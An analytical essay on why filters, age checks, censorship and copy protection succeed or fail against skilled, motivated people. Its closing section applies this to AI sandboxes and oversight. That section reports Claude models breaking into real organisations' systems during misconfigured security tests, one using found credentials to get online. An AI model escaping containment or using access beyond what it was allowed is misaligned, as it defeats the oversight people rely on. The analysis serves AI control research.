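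Switching to a non-compliant site is probably easier for a child than using a VPN, since the child only has to click another search result. It also draws visitors away from the companies that obey the law. One 14-year-old in Ofcom's tracking study, for example, went from one pornography service to 25 after the checks began, though this is a single case.

Some British politicians have proposed barring children from using VPNs. In Australia, a perfectly enforced ban would have reduced the share of children with accounts by at most about 3 percentage points, from 42 to 39 percent, and by less if some VPN users had other ways to keep their accounts. It would not affect sites that ignore the rules. VPN providers would also need to check their customers' ages, and children could try the same false birth dates and borrowed identities on them.

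## How differences in skill affect whether a restriction holds

Children are less sure than many adults that they know far more about the internet than their parents do. In 2010, EU Kids Online, a European research network, asked children aged 9 to 16 whether they knew more about the internet than their parents. Thirty-six percent said this was very true and 31 percent said it was a bit true. Two in three of the 9- and 10-year-olds said it was not true.

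These answers measure confidence, not skill. The network also asked about eight specific skills, and a summary published by the London School of Economics (LSE) reports that children had three of them on average. More than four in ten did not know how to block messages.

EU Kids Online (2020) later asked 12- to 16-year-olds in 19 countries to rate themselves on 11 skills. On average, 90 percent said they could install an app and 79 percent said they could change their privacy settings. Only 59 percent said they found it easy to check whether information online was true, and 43 percent said they could edit content someone else had made. None of the questions was about filters. But using a VPN on a phone takes little more than installing an app and changing a setting, so many children with ordinary skills could probably do it.

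researchED's *Myth-busting* (2019) describes a review of the evidence since 2001 that found no relationship between age and internet know-how. It also cites research linking such know-how to higher income and education. Parents and children usually have these advantages in common, so a very skilled child may well have fairly skilled parents. The gap within a family could then be smaller than the child's ability suggests.

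Another article from LSE argues that children are often the most confident and experimental internet users without understanding the internet better than adults do. Experimenting may be enough to bypass a filter, since a child can find a method that works without knowing why.

Restrictions may also affect how much children learn. *Digital skills risks and wellbeing among European children* reports that in every country studied, children scored lower on digital skills if their parents limited their time and activities online. This may be because parents restrict children who are less able to look after themselves. But if the restrictions cause the lower scores, strictly controlled children will be slower to learn how to bypass a filter and to learn many useful things as well.

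### The engineers on each side

Comparing children's skills with their parents' leaves out the engineers who do most of the technical work. A parent who turns on Apple's Screen Time relies on Apple's engineers, who know far more about the phone than almost any teenager. The parent only has to choose the settings, keep the password secret and notice if something goes wrong.

Children can rely on engineers too. When a 14-year-old uses a VPN on a filtered network, the contest is largely between the filter's maker and the VPN's maker. In the British government's survey, BMG Research found that 37 percent of the children who had used a VPN had set it up themselves. Another 41 percent had help, and 18 percent used one that was already set up at home. Of those who had help, 53 percent got it from a parent and 31 percent from a friend.

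The vendor's engineers also know very little about any particular home. They can't tell that a boy has watched his mother type her password, or that his parents gave him administrator rights so he could install a game. The parents could find this out, but they may not realise it matters. A restriction can therefore fail even when the people behind it are much more skilled than the child.

### The NetAlert filter

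In August 2007, the Australian government began giving families free filtering software under a scheme called NetAlert. Within days, Tom Wood, a 16-year-old from Melbourne, said he had got past it in just over 30 minutes. Higginbottom and Packham (2007) reported in *Student cracks $84m porn filter* that he had shown their newspaper, the Herald Sun, how to deactivate the filter in a few clicks.

Wood said he then beat a second filter in 40 minutes. *Teen cracks AU$84 million porn filter in 30 minutes* (Best, 2007) calls it a new version of the software. Reason's *What's Wrong with Australia?* instead describes it as an Australian-made filter that the government added to its approved list after the newspaper contacted it.

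The A$84 million price made the story more striking, but it is misleading. Some commenters on *Australian Porn Filter Cracked* (2007), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, objected that the money was for a wider filtering programme and that Wood had beaten only one product. Blog comments are a weak source, but reports at the time also described several free filtering programs.

Helen Coonan, the communications minister, disputed that Wood had broken the filter. *Fed* (Desmond, 2007), a news agency report from September, quotes her explanation that Wood had administrator rights on the computer and used software to override the password. "So, it's not as if the filter was hacked into," she said. She accepted that other children might have bypassed it too.

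Coonan's distinction affects who can fix the problem, although the filter stopped working either way. A vendor can correct a software flaw everywhere with one update, but if the child has administrator rights, each family has to remove them. Many families in 2007 probably shared a computer on which everyone had those rights, so her explanation is not very reassuring.

The times of 30 and 40 minutes are Wood's own claims, and he was not a neutral tester. iTnews' *Child beats Australia's national porn filter* describes him as something of a campaigner who thought teaching children to protect themselves was better than filtering. But he demonstrated the bypass to journalists, and Coonan said the filters had been tested again with him, so he very likely did roughly what he claimed.

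The case is weak evidence of how long a typical 16-year-old would need, because a newspaper is unlikely to report on a boy who tried and gave up. One of Schneier's readers suggested that a few hundred thousand children might have tried and one succeeded, though that number is a guess.

### Failures that parents cannot see

Wood's method kept the filter's icon on the toolbar, which could leave his parents believing that the filter still worked (The Sydney Morning Herald, *Teenager cracks govt's $84m porn filter*, 2007).

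This was a second and arguably worse failure, because parents who see the icon don't know that the filter is off. They have no reason to turn it back on, move the computer into the living room or talk to their son, and they may supervise him less than if they had never installed a filter.

How much the icon tells a parent depends on how often it would still be there after a bypass. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her son has disabled the filter. If half of all bypasses removed the icon, seeing it should lower her estimate to

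(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. If every bypass left the icon in place, seeing it should not change her estimate at all. She would learn more by trying to open a blocked page on his computer, although he could have turned the filter back on first.

In the British survey, parents were unaware of a little over a third of the bypasses that children reported. Among children who had set up their own VPN, 71 percent had got past an age check and 24 percent had done so without their parent knowing, both well above the rates for all children. Their parents were therefore unaware in about 34 percent of the successful cases (24/71), much the same share as among all children. The more skilled children do not seem to have been any better at hiding a bypass, and the higher rate of hidden bypasses reflects how many more of them had got past a check.

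Parents' opinions of their controls are a poor test of whether the controls work, because a control that a child has quietly disabled can look the same to a parent as one that works. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 parents and children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia. In families that used parental controls, between 81 and 86 percent of parents and children said they worked, depending on the control. The children's agreement is more informative because they know whether they have got past a control, but those who have done so have a good reason to say that it works.

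A failure can also go unnoticed when nobody hides it, as happened with the second proxy at the school in Western Australia.

### When one success is enough

Schneier thought Wood's case was important mainly because a smart child who could defeat a filter could also write a program that let everyone else defeat it. If he is right, the skill of the average child hardly matters, and a filter has to hold against the most skilled child who tries.

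Consider a school with 500 pupils, each of whom has a 1 percent chance of finding a way past the filter. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99 percent. On average, five pupils would find a way. The same filter would stop an only child at home 99 times in 100, if she had to work alone.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the real figure could easily be higher. In the 2015 British interviews, nearly 10 percent of children aged 12 to 15 said they knew how to turn off a filter. At that rate, even a class of 30 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one child who could.

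The calculation assumes that the pupils' chances are independent, but they aren't, because friends try the same things and watch the same videos. If the 500 pupils formed 50 groups of ten, and the members of each group all succeeded or all failed together, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 40 percent.

The quality of the filter also affects every pupil at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the filter has a weakness pupils could find, and each pupil would then have a 10 percent chance of finding it. Each pupil still has a 1 percent chance of getting through, but the chance that anyone does is only about 10 percent. This more hopeful case is probably unrealistic for most school filters, since none of the services in the 2009 Australian pilot stopped every bypass technique.

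### How fast a method spreads

Schneier compared filters to the technology meant to stop people copying music and films. Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees analysed that technology in a 2002 paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They assumed that some users, possibly experts, will defeat any copy protection, that people will copy things if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. If all three are true, one expert who defeats the protection can supply everybody.

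But Biddle and his co-authors found that weak protection can sometimes work. If a copy could reach everyone instantly, even sophisticated protection would fail. If people shared copies only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would be highly effective, because most groups would never include someone who could defeat it. Most real cases lie between these extremes, where the outcome depends on how fast copies spread.

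They also distinguished between systems according to whether defeating one copy helps people defeat the others. They called systems where it does "break-once, break everywhere", and gave DVD copy protection as an example. The code for defeating it spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such code. Filters differ in the same way. A child who learns her father's password can get past the controls in one home, while a flaw in a popular app could affect every family that uses it.

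A way of bypassing a filter is easier to stop than the spread of a leaked film. Better copy protection does not remove the copies people already have. A bypass has to work each time it is used, so an update to the filter can stop it wherever the update is installed. The exception is when a child saves the restricted material and passes it on. Then only one child needs to get past the filter, and fixing the filter afterwards does not remove the copies.

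The damage done by a method of bypassing a school's filter depends on how quickly the school or vendor responds. Suppose one pupil finds a method and the number of pupils using it doubles every week. Four pupils would be using it after two weeks, 16 after four weeks, and 256, more than half of the school, after eight. In practice, growth would slow as fewer interested pupils remained. Still, a school that blocked the method after four weeks instead of eight would prevent most of the harm.

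This makes undetected failures more serious, because nobody can start fixing a problem they haven't noticed. At the Australian school, students could use the second proxy in both 2010 and 2011.

### Learning from friends and videos

The British survey supports the idea that a few children find methods and many others copy them. BMG Research asked children who had got past an age check how they had learned to do it. The most common answer was friends their own age, at 50 percent in the summary and 59 percent in the main text, where the category is "friends or others their own age" and may be slightly broader. Twenty-one percent had worked it out for themselves, 18 percent had learned from online videos and 10 percent from a parent.

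Just over one in five children had worked out alone how to get around the age limit. This is surprising because the most common method was to give a false birth date, which children hardly need to be taught. Their friends may instead have told them that the site would not check the date, or that nobody had got into trouble.

Children seem to depend more on others when they want adult content. Of those who had got past a check to reach it, only 14 percent had worked out how on their own, while 28 percent had used online videos and 26 percent had learned from older friends. The difference might be because pornography sites in Britain now have to use stronger checks, but the survey does not show which checks these children had faced.

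Brothers and sisters also pass on methods. In homes with four or more children, 23 percent of those who had got past a check had learned from a sibling. In the largest households, 54 percent of children had got past a check, compared with 35 percent of only children. Siblings may not account for the whole gap, because large families also differ in other ways, including how closely parents can supervise each child.

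Videos can spread a method much further than friends can. Elgedawy, Bissahoyo and colleagues (2024), in *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention*, searched YouTube and TikTok in March 2023 using phrases that a parent or child might type. They watched 839 videos and found 399 relevant ones, split almost equally between advice for parents and advice for children. The split reflects their choice of searches, so it does not show how many videos of each kind exist.

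The median video for children had 50,442 views, compared with 5,684 for parents. Ninety-two percent of the children's videos gave explicit steps, compared with 71 percent of the parents' videos. But the children's videos were less accurate, at 77 percent compared with 91 percent. Elgedawy and colleagues also tried accounts registered to users of different ages and found no noteworthy difference in the results, so the platforms were apparently not hiding this advice from minors.

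These numbers do not measure how many children bypassed a filter. Some viewers were adults, some were only curious, and some will have found that the method did not work. Under one VPN video with 111,000 views, a commenter wrote "blocked...". The researchers judged the videos' accuracy by watching them, and even correct advice can fail on a particular school's network.

A public video also shows the method to the filter's vendor. An engineer who runs the same searches as a 13-year-old can see which methods children are trying and how popular they are, then block some of them in the next update. This helps less against methods that avoid the filter altogether, such as using a phone's mobile data.

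### Whether skilled children succeed more often

The same survey provides a rough test of whether skill helps. Of the children who had set up a VPN themselves, 71 percent had got past an age check at some time, compared with 33 percent of those who had never used one.

This does not prove that skill caused the difference. The percentages are based on all the children in each group, including those who had never tried, so a child with no interest in getting past a check lowers the figure as much as one who tried and failed.

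Age explains some of the gap, because older children are more likely both to use VPNs and to have got past a check. But the rate was no higher than 43 percent in any of the survey's three age groups, so age alone could not plausibly raise it to 71 percent.

Motive is a more serious problem, because a child who badly wants something off limits may both set up a VPN and lie about her age, and the lie needs almost no skill. Children who use VPNs have also had more practice with age checks. Sixty-six percent of current VPN users had encountered a stronger check, such as a face scan, compared with 38 percent of other children. The questions also covered a child's whole life, so some children may have got past their first check long before they had heard of a VPN.

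Comparing different kinds of VPN users helps a little. Among all children who had ever used one, 56 percent had got past a check. If 37 percent of them had set up the VPN themselves, the rate among the others must have been roughly

(0.56 − 0.37 × 0.71) / 0.63 ≈ 0.47.

The rate rises from 33 percent among children who had never used a VPN to about 47 percent among those who had used one but not set it up alone, and to 71 percent among those who had set one up alone. Skill could explain this rise, but so could motive, since setting up a VPN takes more determination than using one that a parent has already installed.

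A better study would first test children's skills, then ask all of them to try to get past the same controls. Researchers would then know that every child had tried, and could measure how much skill affects whether each type of control holds.

### AI assistants and the skill a child needs

AI assistants could make skill less important, but there seems to be no published evidence yet on whether they help children bypass restrictions. Surveys show only that many children have access to them. The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026) reports that 40 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds in France use general-purpose AI tools every week, but only 26 percent of their parents realise it. In the Family Online Safety Institute survey, 38 percent of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27 percent of parents thought their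 child had.

Unlike a video, an assistant could in principle answer questions about the child's own device and suggest what to try next. That might help a child whose first attempt failed. How much it would help depends on whether the assistant refuses and whether its answers are right.

Most age checks are already easy to bypass, so an assistant could not make it much easier. In the British survey, 71 percent of the children who had pretended to be someone else to get past a check said it was easy, as did 64 percent of those who had changed their apparent location. An assistant would probably make more difference with well-configured controls on a child's own device, which are harder to bypass.

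Advice from an assistant is also harder for a vendor to discover than a popular video, because it appears in a private conversation. If many children learned this way, a method could become common before the vendor had heard of it. Parents could use the same assistants to set up their controls properly and work out how to test them.

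## How motive, effort and penalties decide who tries

Skill affects whether children succeed in bypassing a filter, but whether they try depends more on how much they want the blocked content, how much effort it takes to reach, and what they expect to happen if an adult finds out.

### A simple model

Suppose a person tries a bypass when

*V* > *E* + *qP*,

where *V* is the value of access to that person, *E* is the effort of the bypass, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *P* is the penalty. All of these need the same unit, so for a child they could be the minutes of washing-up she would do to gain something or avoid it.

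Suppose a school blocks a games site, and finding a way past the filter takes about an hour of searching and failed attempts. The school catches one in ten of the pupils who get past and confiscates their phones for a week. Any of them would do up to 200 minutes of washing-up to avoid that penalty. The effort and the expected penalty then add up to 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 80 minutes.

Maya is mildly curious about the site and would do 10 minutes of washing-up to get access. Leo likes games and would do 50. Priya would do 200, because all her friends play there. Only Priya tries. Once she finds a method, she shows it to the others. Copying it takes five minutes, so the total burden of getting past the filter falls to the equivalent of 25 minutes of washing-up.

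| | Value of access | Working alone (cost 80) | After Priya shares her method (cost 25) | The same, if the school never checks (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | Doesn't try | Doesn't try | Tries |
| Leo | 50 | Doesn't try | Tries | Tries |
| Priya | 200 | Tries | Tries | Tries |

Sharing the method changes only Leo's behaviour, so the damage to the filter depends on how many pupils, like him, have a value between 25 and 80. Only the small risk of losing her phone now stops Maya.

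The school could stop Leo again by catching one pupil in four instead of one in ten, which would raise the cost to 55. To stop Priya with the same penalty, it would have to catch more than 97 percent.

A skilled child needs less effort to bypass a filter and may be harder to catch, but skill doesn't change what the child gains from the bypass. The model leaves out the chance that a bypass fails, which makes trying less attractive. It also assumes that children weigh effort, risk and reward sensibly, but many will misjudge the chance of getting caught, and some enjoy the effort of beating a filter. The numbers are invented, and the model is useful mainly for working out who would respond to a change.

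### Free tools that students left unused

An experiment in China reduced the effort of bypassing a filter almost to zero. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018, published in the American Economic Review in 2019), Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past the Great Firewall, the national filter that blocks many foreign websites. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically.

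Only 55 percent of the students who received just the subscription to the bypass tool ever activated it. Chen and Yang also gave some students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86 percent of them activated it within a week, so a general habit of ignoring free offers can't explain the lower rate for the bypass tool. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool hardly used it. Fewer than 5 percent of the active users regularly read foreign news sites.

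Active users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang also report that 77 percent of male participants and 62 percent of female participants used the tool to view pornography at least once, presumably counting only those who had activated it. The tool made news and pornography equally easy to reach, so the difference in use came from what the students wanted. Fear is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since students viewed pornography knowing that the service logged their browsing.

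Chen and Yang could not see what students read on encrypted sites such as Twitter, so some may have found political news there. But the time students spent on foreign sites did not rise when there was more sensitive news to read.

A random subgroup received encouragement as well as the tool. For two months they got newsletters describing foreign news outlets, which had no visible effect. Over the next two months the newsletters included four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Reading time on the site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among the students who had activated the tool, and much of the increase lasted for the remaining year of the study, after the payments had stopped. By the end, about 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew their subscriptions.

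A restriction that depends on people having little motive to get around it can therefore weaken even if nobody becomes more skilled. Students could easily have read the newspaper for months before the quizzes, but it took a few dollars for them to find out that they valued it. According to Chen and Yang's calculations, Chinese censorship could survive if many more students got free access, but not if every student also got the encouragement. Parents who rely on a child's lack of interest face a similar risk, because a new friend or a popular game could make the child interested within a week.

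### Censorship as added effort

The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains Chinese censorship in similar terms. As Chen and Yang summarise her 2018 work, the government takes advantage of people's low demand for political information by adding friction, such as slow connections. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for getting past censorship, argues that these measures have large effects even though they only make information harder to reach, not impossible.

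The barriers to getting around the filter were fairly low. When the experiment began, bypass tools were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. Yet Chen and Yang cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of the country's internet users regularly bought one. They believe the government could have disrupted the tools much more thoroughly but chose not to, presumably because many businesses needed them. The government seems to have been satisfied with a filter that stopped nearly everyone who had little interest in getting around it.

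The experiment is better evidence that the students had little motive than that small obstacles work, since most of them ignored foreign news even after the obstacle was gone. To see how a small obstacle affects people who want something, we need a case in which the authorities block a service people already use.

### The day China blocked Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Chen and Yang cite a study by Hobbs and Roberts (2018), who counted the people posting to Instagram each day with a location in mainland China. The number fell by 47 percent, and the other 53 percent kept posting but needed a bypass tool to do so.

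Most of them apparently had to get a VPN. Hobbs and Roberts found that one VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Using a VPN became easier almost as quickly. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, users of one discussion forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

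As the Open Technology Fund points out, these people could have used a VPN before the block, but they downloaded one only afterwards, so a sudden gain in skill does not explain the change. In the model, *V* had jumped, because the block now cut them off from their friends and their own photographs. The people who kept using Instagram had also been getting more likes and comments than those who stopped.

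The 53 percent is probably too high for Instagram users in general, since people who post with a location tag are likely to be more committed than those who only browse. Even in this group, nearly half gave up when continuing required an app that many people managed to install in a day. The block therefore both supports Roberts's view of friction and shows its limits.

The Instagram block also unintentionally led people to other blocked sites, because a VPN opens them all at once. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. On the day of the block, the rate of new Twitter sign-ups in mainland China rose by more than 600 percent. Interest in the protests is an unlikely explanation, because there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available. Almost 80 percent of the accounts that the new users first followed were about entertainment or sport, but views of blocked Chinese-language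 Wikipedia pages, including political ones, also rose.

A bypass tool is thus worth as much as everything the filter blocks put together. Suppose a school blocks three sites that are each worth 30 minutes of washing-up to Leo, and getting around the filter is as unappealing to him as 80 minutes of it. He wouldn't bother for any one site, but together they are worth 90 minutes, so he will try. He can then also reach the pornography that the school was most anxious to block, although he had no interest in it when he started. This is another reason for a school to block only what it needs to. Chinese adults losing their photographs are an imperfect comparison with pupils, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to China.

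A sudden block is probably the worst case for a filter, because people already have a habit they want to keep. Motive can also rise while the filter stays unchanged. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports this happening during the pandemic. A filter that held last year may therefore fail this year because of a news event.

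### What children say would deter them

In the British government's survey, BMG Research asked children who had got past an age check what might make them less likely to do it again. They could choose several answers.

| Possible deterrent | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Checks that are harder to get around or seem more accurate | 44% |
| Worry that the service would permanently ban their account | 40% |
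| Parents being told if they tried | 39% |
| A better understanding of the risks | 36% |
| Worry about getting into trouble with parents | 36% |
| Nothing | 12% |

BMG's summary describes the top three measures as chosen by "a large majority", but the table shows that each was chosen as a reason to stop by fewer than half of these children. Only about one in eight rejected every measure.

Harder checks raise the effort, a ban is a penalty, and telling parents makes a child more likely to get caught. All three scored about the same, which gives the model some support. However, children are guessing about their own future behaviour, and a child who expects a ban to stop her may feel differently when all her friends are on the app. The answers also come only from children who had already got past a check, so they leave out those with little motive whom a small obstacle had stopped.

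An account ban is a harsher penalty for a child who has more to lose. A fifteen-year-old with four years of messages and photographs on an account has a good reason to protect it, whereas a ten-year-old who opened hers yesterday can open another. A visitor to a pornography site may have no account, so a ban would be no threat.

Telling parents would matter less if they already know. A quarter of parents in the survey said their child had got past a check, and telling those parents would be unlikely to lead to a penalty.

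Warnings about risk seem to be an even weaker deterrent, because the children who had got past a check knew about the risks and went ahead. About half of them recognised that they might see upsetting content, 45 percent mentioned talking to strangers, and only 6 percent thought that none of the listed risks applied to them. Still, 42 percent of children who had used a VPN said that understanding the risks better would put them off, compared with 32 percent of those who had not, so the more experienced children were not more dismissive.

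### Harmful material that nobody was looking for

Children often see the material that worries adults most without wanting to. BMG Research asked those who had seen various kinds of content in the past three months how they had most recently come across it.

| Type of content | While scrolling | By searching |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content | 40% | 25% |
| Violent content | 66% | 8% |
| Hateful content | 62% | 6% |
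| Content about self-harm | 57% | 13% |
| Unrealistic body types | 74% | 7% |

The rest came across it in other ways, such as in comments or when someone sent it to them. For explicit content, boys were about as likely to have searched for it (32 percent) as to have come across it while scrolling (34 percent), but for girls the figures were 16 and 50 percent.

A child who comes across a violent video while scrolling had no prior wish to see it and made no effort to find it. If a filter removed the video from her feed, she would be unlikely to try to bypass it, however skilled she is, because she would not know there was anything to bypass.

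But some of the scrolling happened on services that children had got past an age check to use. Of the children who had both got past a check and recently seen explicit content, 35 percent had seen it only after getting past a check, and another 45 percent had seen it both that way and without getting past one. Among those who had pretended to be someone else to pass a check, more wanted social media they were too young for (41 percent) than adult content (20 percent). As with Instagram, children get past a restriction because of their friends and then come across other things it would have blocked.

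A service could reduce this by filtering what it shows to everyone whose age it has not properly checked. Children would have much less reason to resist the filtering than a rule that kept them off the service altogether.

### When no route is left

A restriction can hold against a more skilled party if there is no way past it, if every way past it is more trouble than the reward is worth, if it only needs to hold for a short time, or if the overseer notices attempts and penalises them. In practice, restrictions usually depend on several of these.

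An allowlist for a young child comes closest to removing every way around the restrictions. If a six-year-old's tablet opens only twenty apps that her parents have chosen, and only they can add another, she can't find an unreviewed site or install a VPN. She could still use her brother's phone or her mother's password, but she would have to want something quite badly to do so, and most six-year-olds have little idea what the list leaves out.

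The allowlist may therefore hold mostly because the child is six. The same tablet would keep a fifteen-year-old from her homework, her friends and most of what she enjoys, so she would have much more reason to get past it. The technical barrier would be just as strong, but she would work much harder to find ways around it.

Lockable phone pouches are a better test because teenagers want their phones very much. Schools that use them have pupils lock their phones away for the day. Knowing how to configure a router or a VPN doesn't help a pupil get around a locked pouch. Pupils can only get around it physically, such as by keeping back a second phone, and they then have to use the phone where a teacher may see it.

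In *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (2026), Burland, Carminucci and colleagues studied about 3.3 million students at 4,600 American schools between 2021 and 2026. Strict phone bans that used pouches raised students' yearly progress in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations. The effect is small by the standards of education research, but they equate it to one or two extra weeks of teaching a year, or about half of what American students were losing annually before the pandemic. The bans also seemed to reduce the share of students whose reading fell sharply in a given year. NPR's *Do school cellphone bans work?* (2026) notes that the result differs from those of earlier studies.

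Test scores are an indirect measure of whether the pouches kept phones locked up. If every phone stayed locked, the result means phones had been lowering students' scores by about 0.01 standard deviations a year. If half the students kept using theirs and got no benefit from the pouches, having a phone would have lowered each student's scores by about twice as much. The study is good evidence that pouches change something, but weaker evidence of how many students get past them.

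Burland and colleagues found effects of similar size for statewide bans on phones during lessons or for the whole school day. They warn that scores in those states may already have been following a different trend, so this comparison does not show that banning phones works as well as locking them away.

Pupils also have less reason to bypass a pouch because it is temporary. A pupil gets her phone back at the end of the day, so a bypass gives her access only a few hours earlier. A social media age limit of 16 means a twelve-year-old must wait four years, so she has far more to gain by getting past it.

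### Copy protection that has to last twelve weeks

Game publishers use copy protection knowing that somebody will probably defeat it. Denuvo, the best-known system for PC games, makes a game hard to copy and run without paying. The people trying to remove it are often highly skilled.

The economist William Volckmann estimated what publishers lose when someone cracks a game's copy protection. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, his study covered 86 games that used Denuvo and came out on Steam between 2014 and 2022. His method, which he explains in a quote on TweakTown, relies on the largely random time it takes to crack the protection, so games that lost it early can be compared with similar games that kept it.

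A game whose protection failed in the first week lost about 20 percent of its revenue. If the protection lasted six weeks, the loss was about 5 percent. After twelve weeks, most games earn so little that there was practically nothing left to protect. Volckmann concludes in heise online's *Games* that publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses", and might even gain customers who dislike it.

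These estimates are rough. Steam does not publish sales figures, so Volckmann inferred them from user reviews and player counts, and press accounts of the average loss range from 15 to about 20 percent. But the conclusion that early protection is worth much more than late protection would hold even if the errors were fairly large.

Publishers behave as if copy protection matters mainly in the first months after a game's release. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, explains that Denuvo charges for as long as a game uses it, and that many publishers quietly drop it a couple of months after release. In the past, pirated copies would then appear almost at once, but by that time the protection had served its purpose.

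Some restrictions on children only have to hold for a short time, such as keeping phones out of an exam. A filter meant to protect a child from age 8 to 16 has to keep working for all eight years, since a failure in the third year matters about as much as one in the first month.

Twelve weeks of protection became much harder to achieve in 2026. Early that year, pirates began getting past Denuvo on the day of release, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Volckmann's study covers only games from 2022 or earlier, so it is a good guide to the value of twelve weeks of protection, but not a reliable one to whether publishers can still get them.

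To use the new method, players had to switch off security features in Windows before running a file from an unknown source. McNally reports that some took the risk and others did not. The restriction still held for the second group, although the method was public and apparently worked, because a free game wasn't worth risking an infected computer. That protection was also fragile, because an anonymous person known as voices38 was releasing copies that didn't require players to switch off those features, and these became popular.

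### Getting caught

In September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court for defeating its protection on 26 games. Van der Sar suggests that a ruling for the company might frighten others even if nobody identifies the defendant. Later that month, a group known for the release-day method shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). But GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool* reports that voices38 promised to defeat the protection again.

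Both reactions fit the model. A lawsuit adds the same kind of penalty for everyone, but people differ in how likely they think they are to get caught and in how much they value carrying on. With copy protection, one person who isn't deterred can supply all the waiting players, so deterring most of the people with the skill to break it may achieve little.

A school is in a better position, because each pupil has to get past the filter herself, and every pupil it deters is a real gain. But a penalty deters nobody if the overseer never notices. Rearranging the model gives the penalty needed to stop someone:

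*P* > (*V* − *E*) / *q*.

Once Priya has shared her method, Leo's value minus his effort is 45 minutes of washing-up. If the school catches one pupil in ten, the penalty has to be worse for him than 450 minutes of washing-up to deter him. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be worse than 4,500 minutes, or 75 hours, which is more than any sensible school would impose for playing a game. At the high school in Western Australia, nobody read the filter's logs, so *q* was close to zero and no punishment could have been large enough to compensate.

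Better detection is usually fairer than harsher punishment, since a school that catches half of the pupils who bypass its filter can punish them mildly. But detection is the easiest part of the model for a skilled pupil to undermine, by using a method that leaves nothing in the logs. Phones in classrooms are an exception, because a teacher can see them without technical knowledge.

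## What the record implies for AI systems more capable than their overseers

The record on children suggests an argument about AI systems:

1. Restrictions have failed against parties who were more skilled and more motivated than their overseers.
2. AI systems will be more skilled than their overseers.
3. AI systems may have motives to get past restrictions.
4. So restrictions alone will not hold against AI systems.

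A motive here need be no more than a tendency to work towards some result, whether or not the system feels anything.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes confining a system to an isolated computer or deliberately keeping it weak. Bostrom expected it to help only temporarily, at best, so he thought developers would eventually have to get a system's motives right.

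Access restrictions are a form of capability control. A common one for AI is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Parents who discuss pornography with a teenager are trying something closer to motivation selection, though they have much less influence over the result than Bostrom had in mind.

### Most of the failures needed little skill

The first premise is true, but the childhood record supports it less strongly than the number of failures suggests. Many of the Australian children who kept their social media accounts said they had faced no age check, and British children who got past one most often did so by giving a false birth date. The high school in Western Australia left a second proxy open, and Tom Wood apparently had administrator rights. A child no more skilled than her parents could have got past most of these restrictions.

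There is little direct evidence that skilled children defeat good restrictions, because the surveys either included too few skilled children or could not separate skill from motive. The evidence is better for skilled adults, who have repeatedly defeated the copy protection on PC games.

The childhood record is better evidence that overseers often fail to set up, check and enforce their restrictions than that superior skill defeats good ones. A restriction that fails against an ordinary eleven-year-old is unlikely to stop a more capable party. But if neglect causes most failures, developers have more to gain from improving their restrictions than they would if skill could defeat even good ones, and a careful developer could do much better than most schools and parents.

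### Whose skill counts

The second premise is already partly true, because current AI models are good at breaking into computers. Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models for this ability. In a July 2026 report on its own incidents, Anthropic mentions that OpenAI's models have broken out of an isolated test. Barriers have therefore sometimes failed even when they were in place.

Comparing an AI system only with its overseers leaves out the help they have. Just as parents rely on a filter's engineers, a developer can rely on security specialists and on other AI systems that check each action before it runs. The relevant comparison is between the AI system and everything that protects the sandbox. Monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor, though nobody can be sure that they will keep pace.

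Skilled people can also lack local knowledge, as when the makers of parental controls don't know how a particular home is set up. Anthropic's engineers presumably understand networks very well, but they did not know that some of their tests were connected to the internet.

### Four tests left online

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration in them gave the models internet access, although the instructions stated that they had none.

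The set-up was faulty, like the school's second proxy, and no model had to defeat a working barrier. But a model called Mythos 5 did more than use an already open connection, because it got online with credentials it had found during the exercise. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

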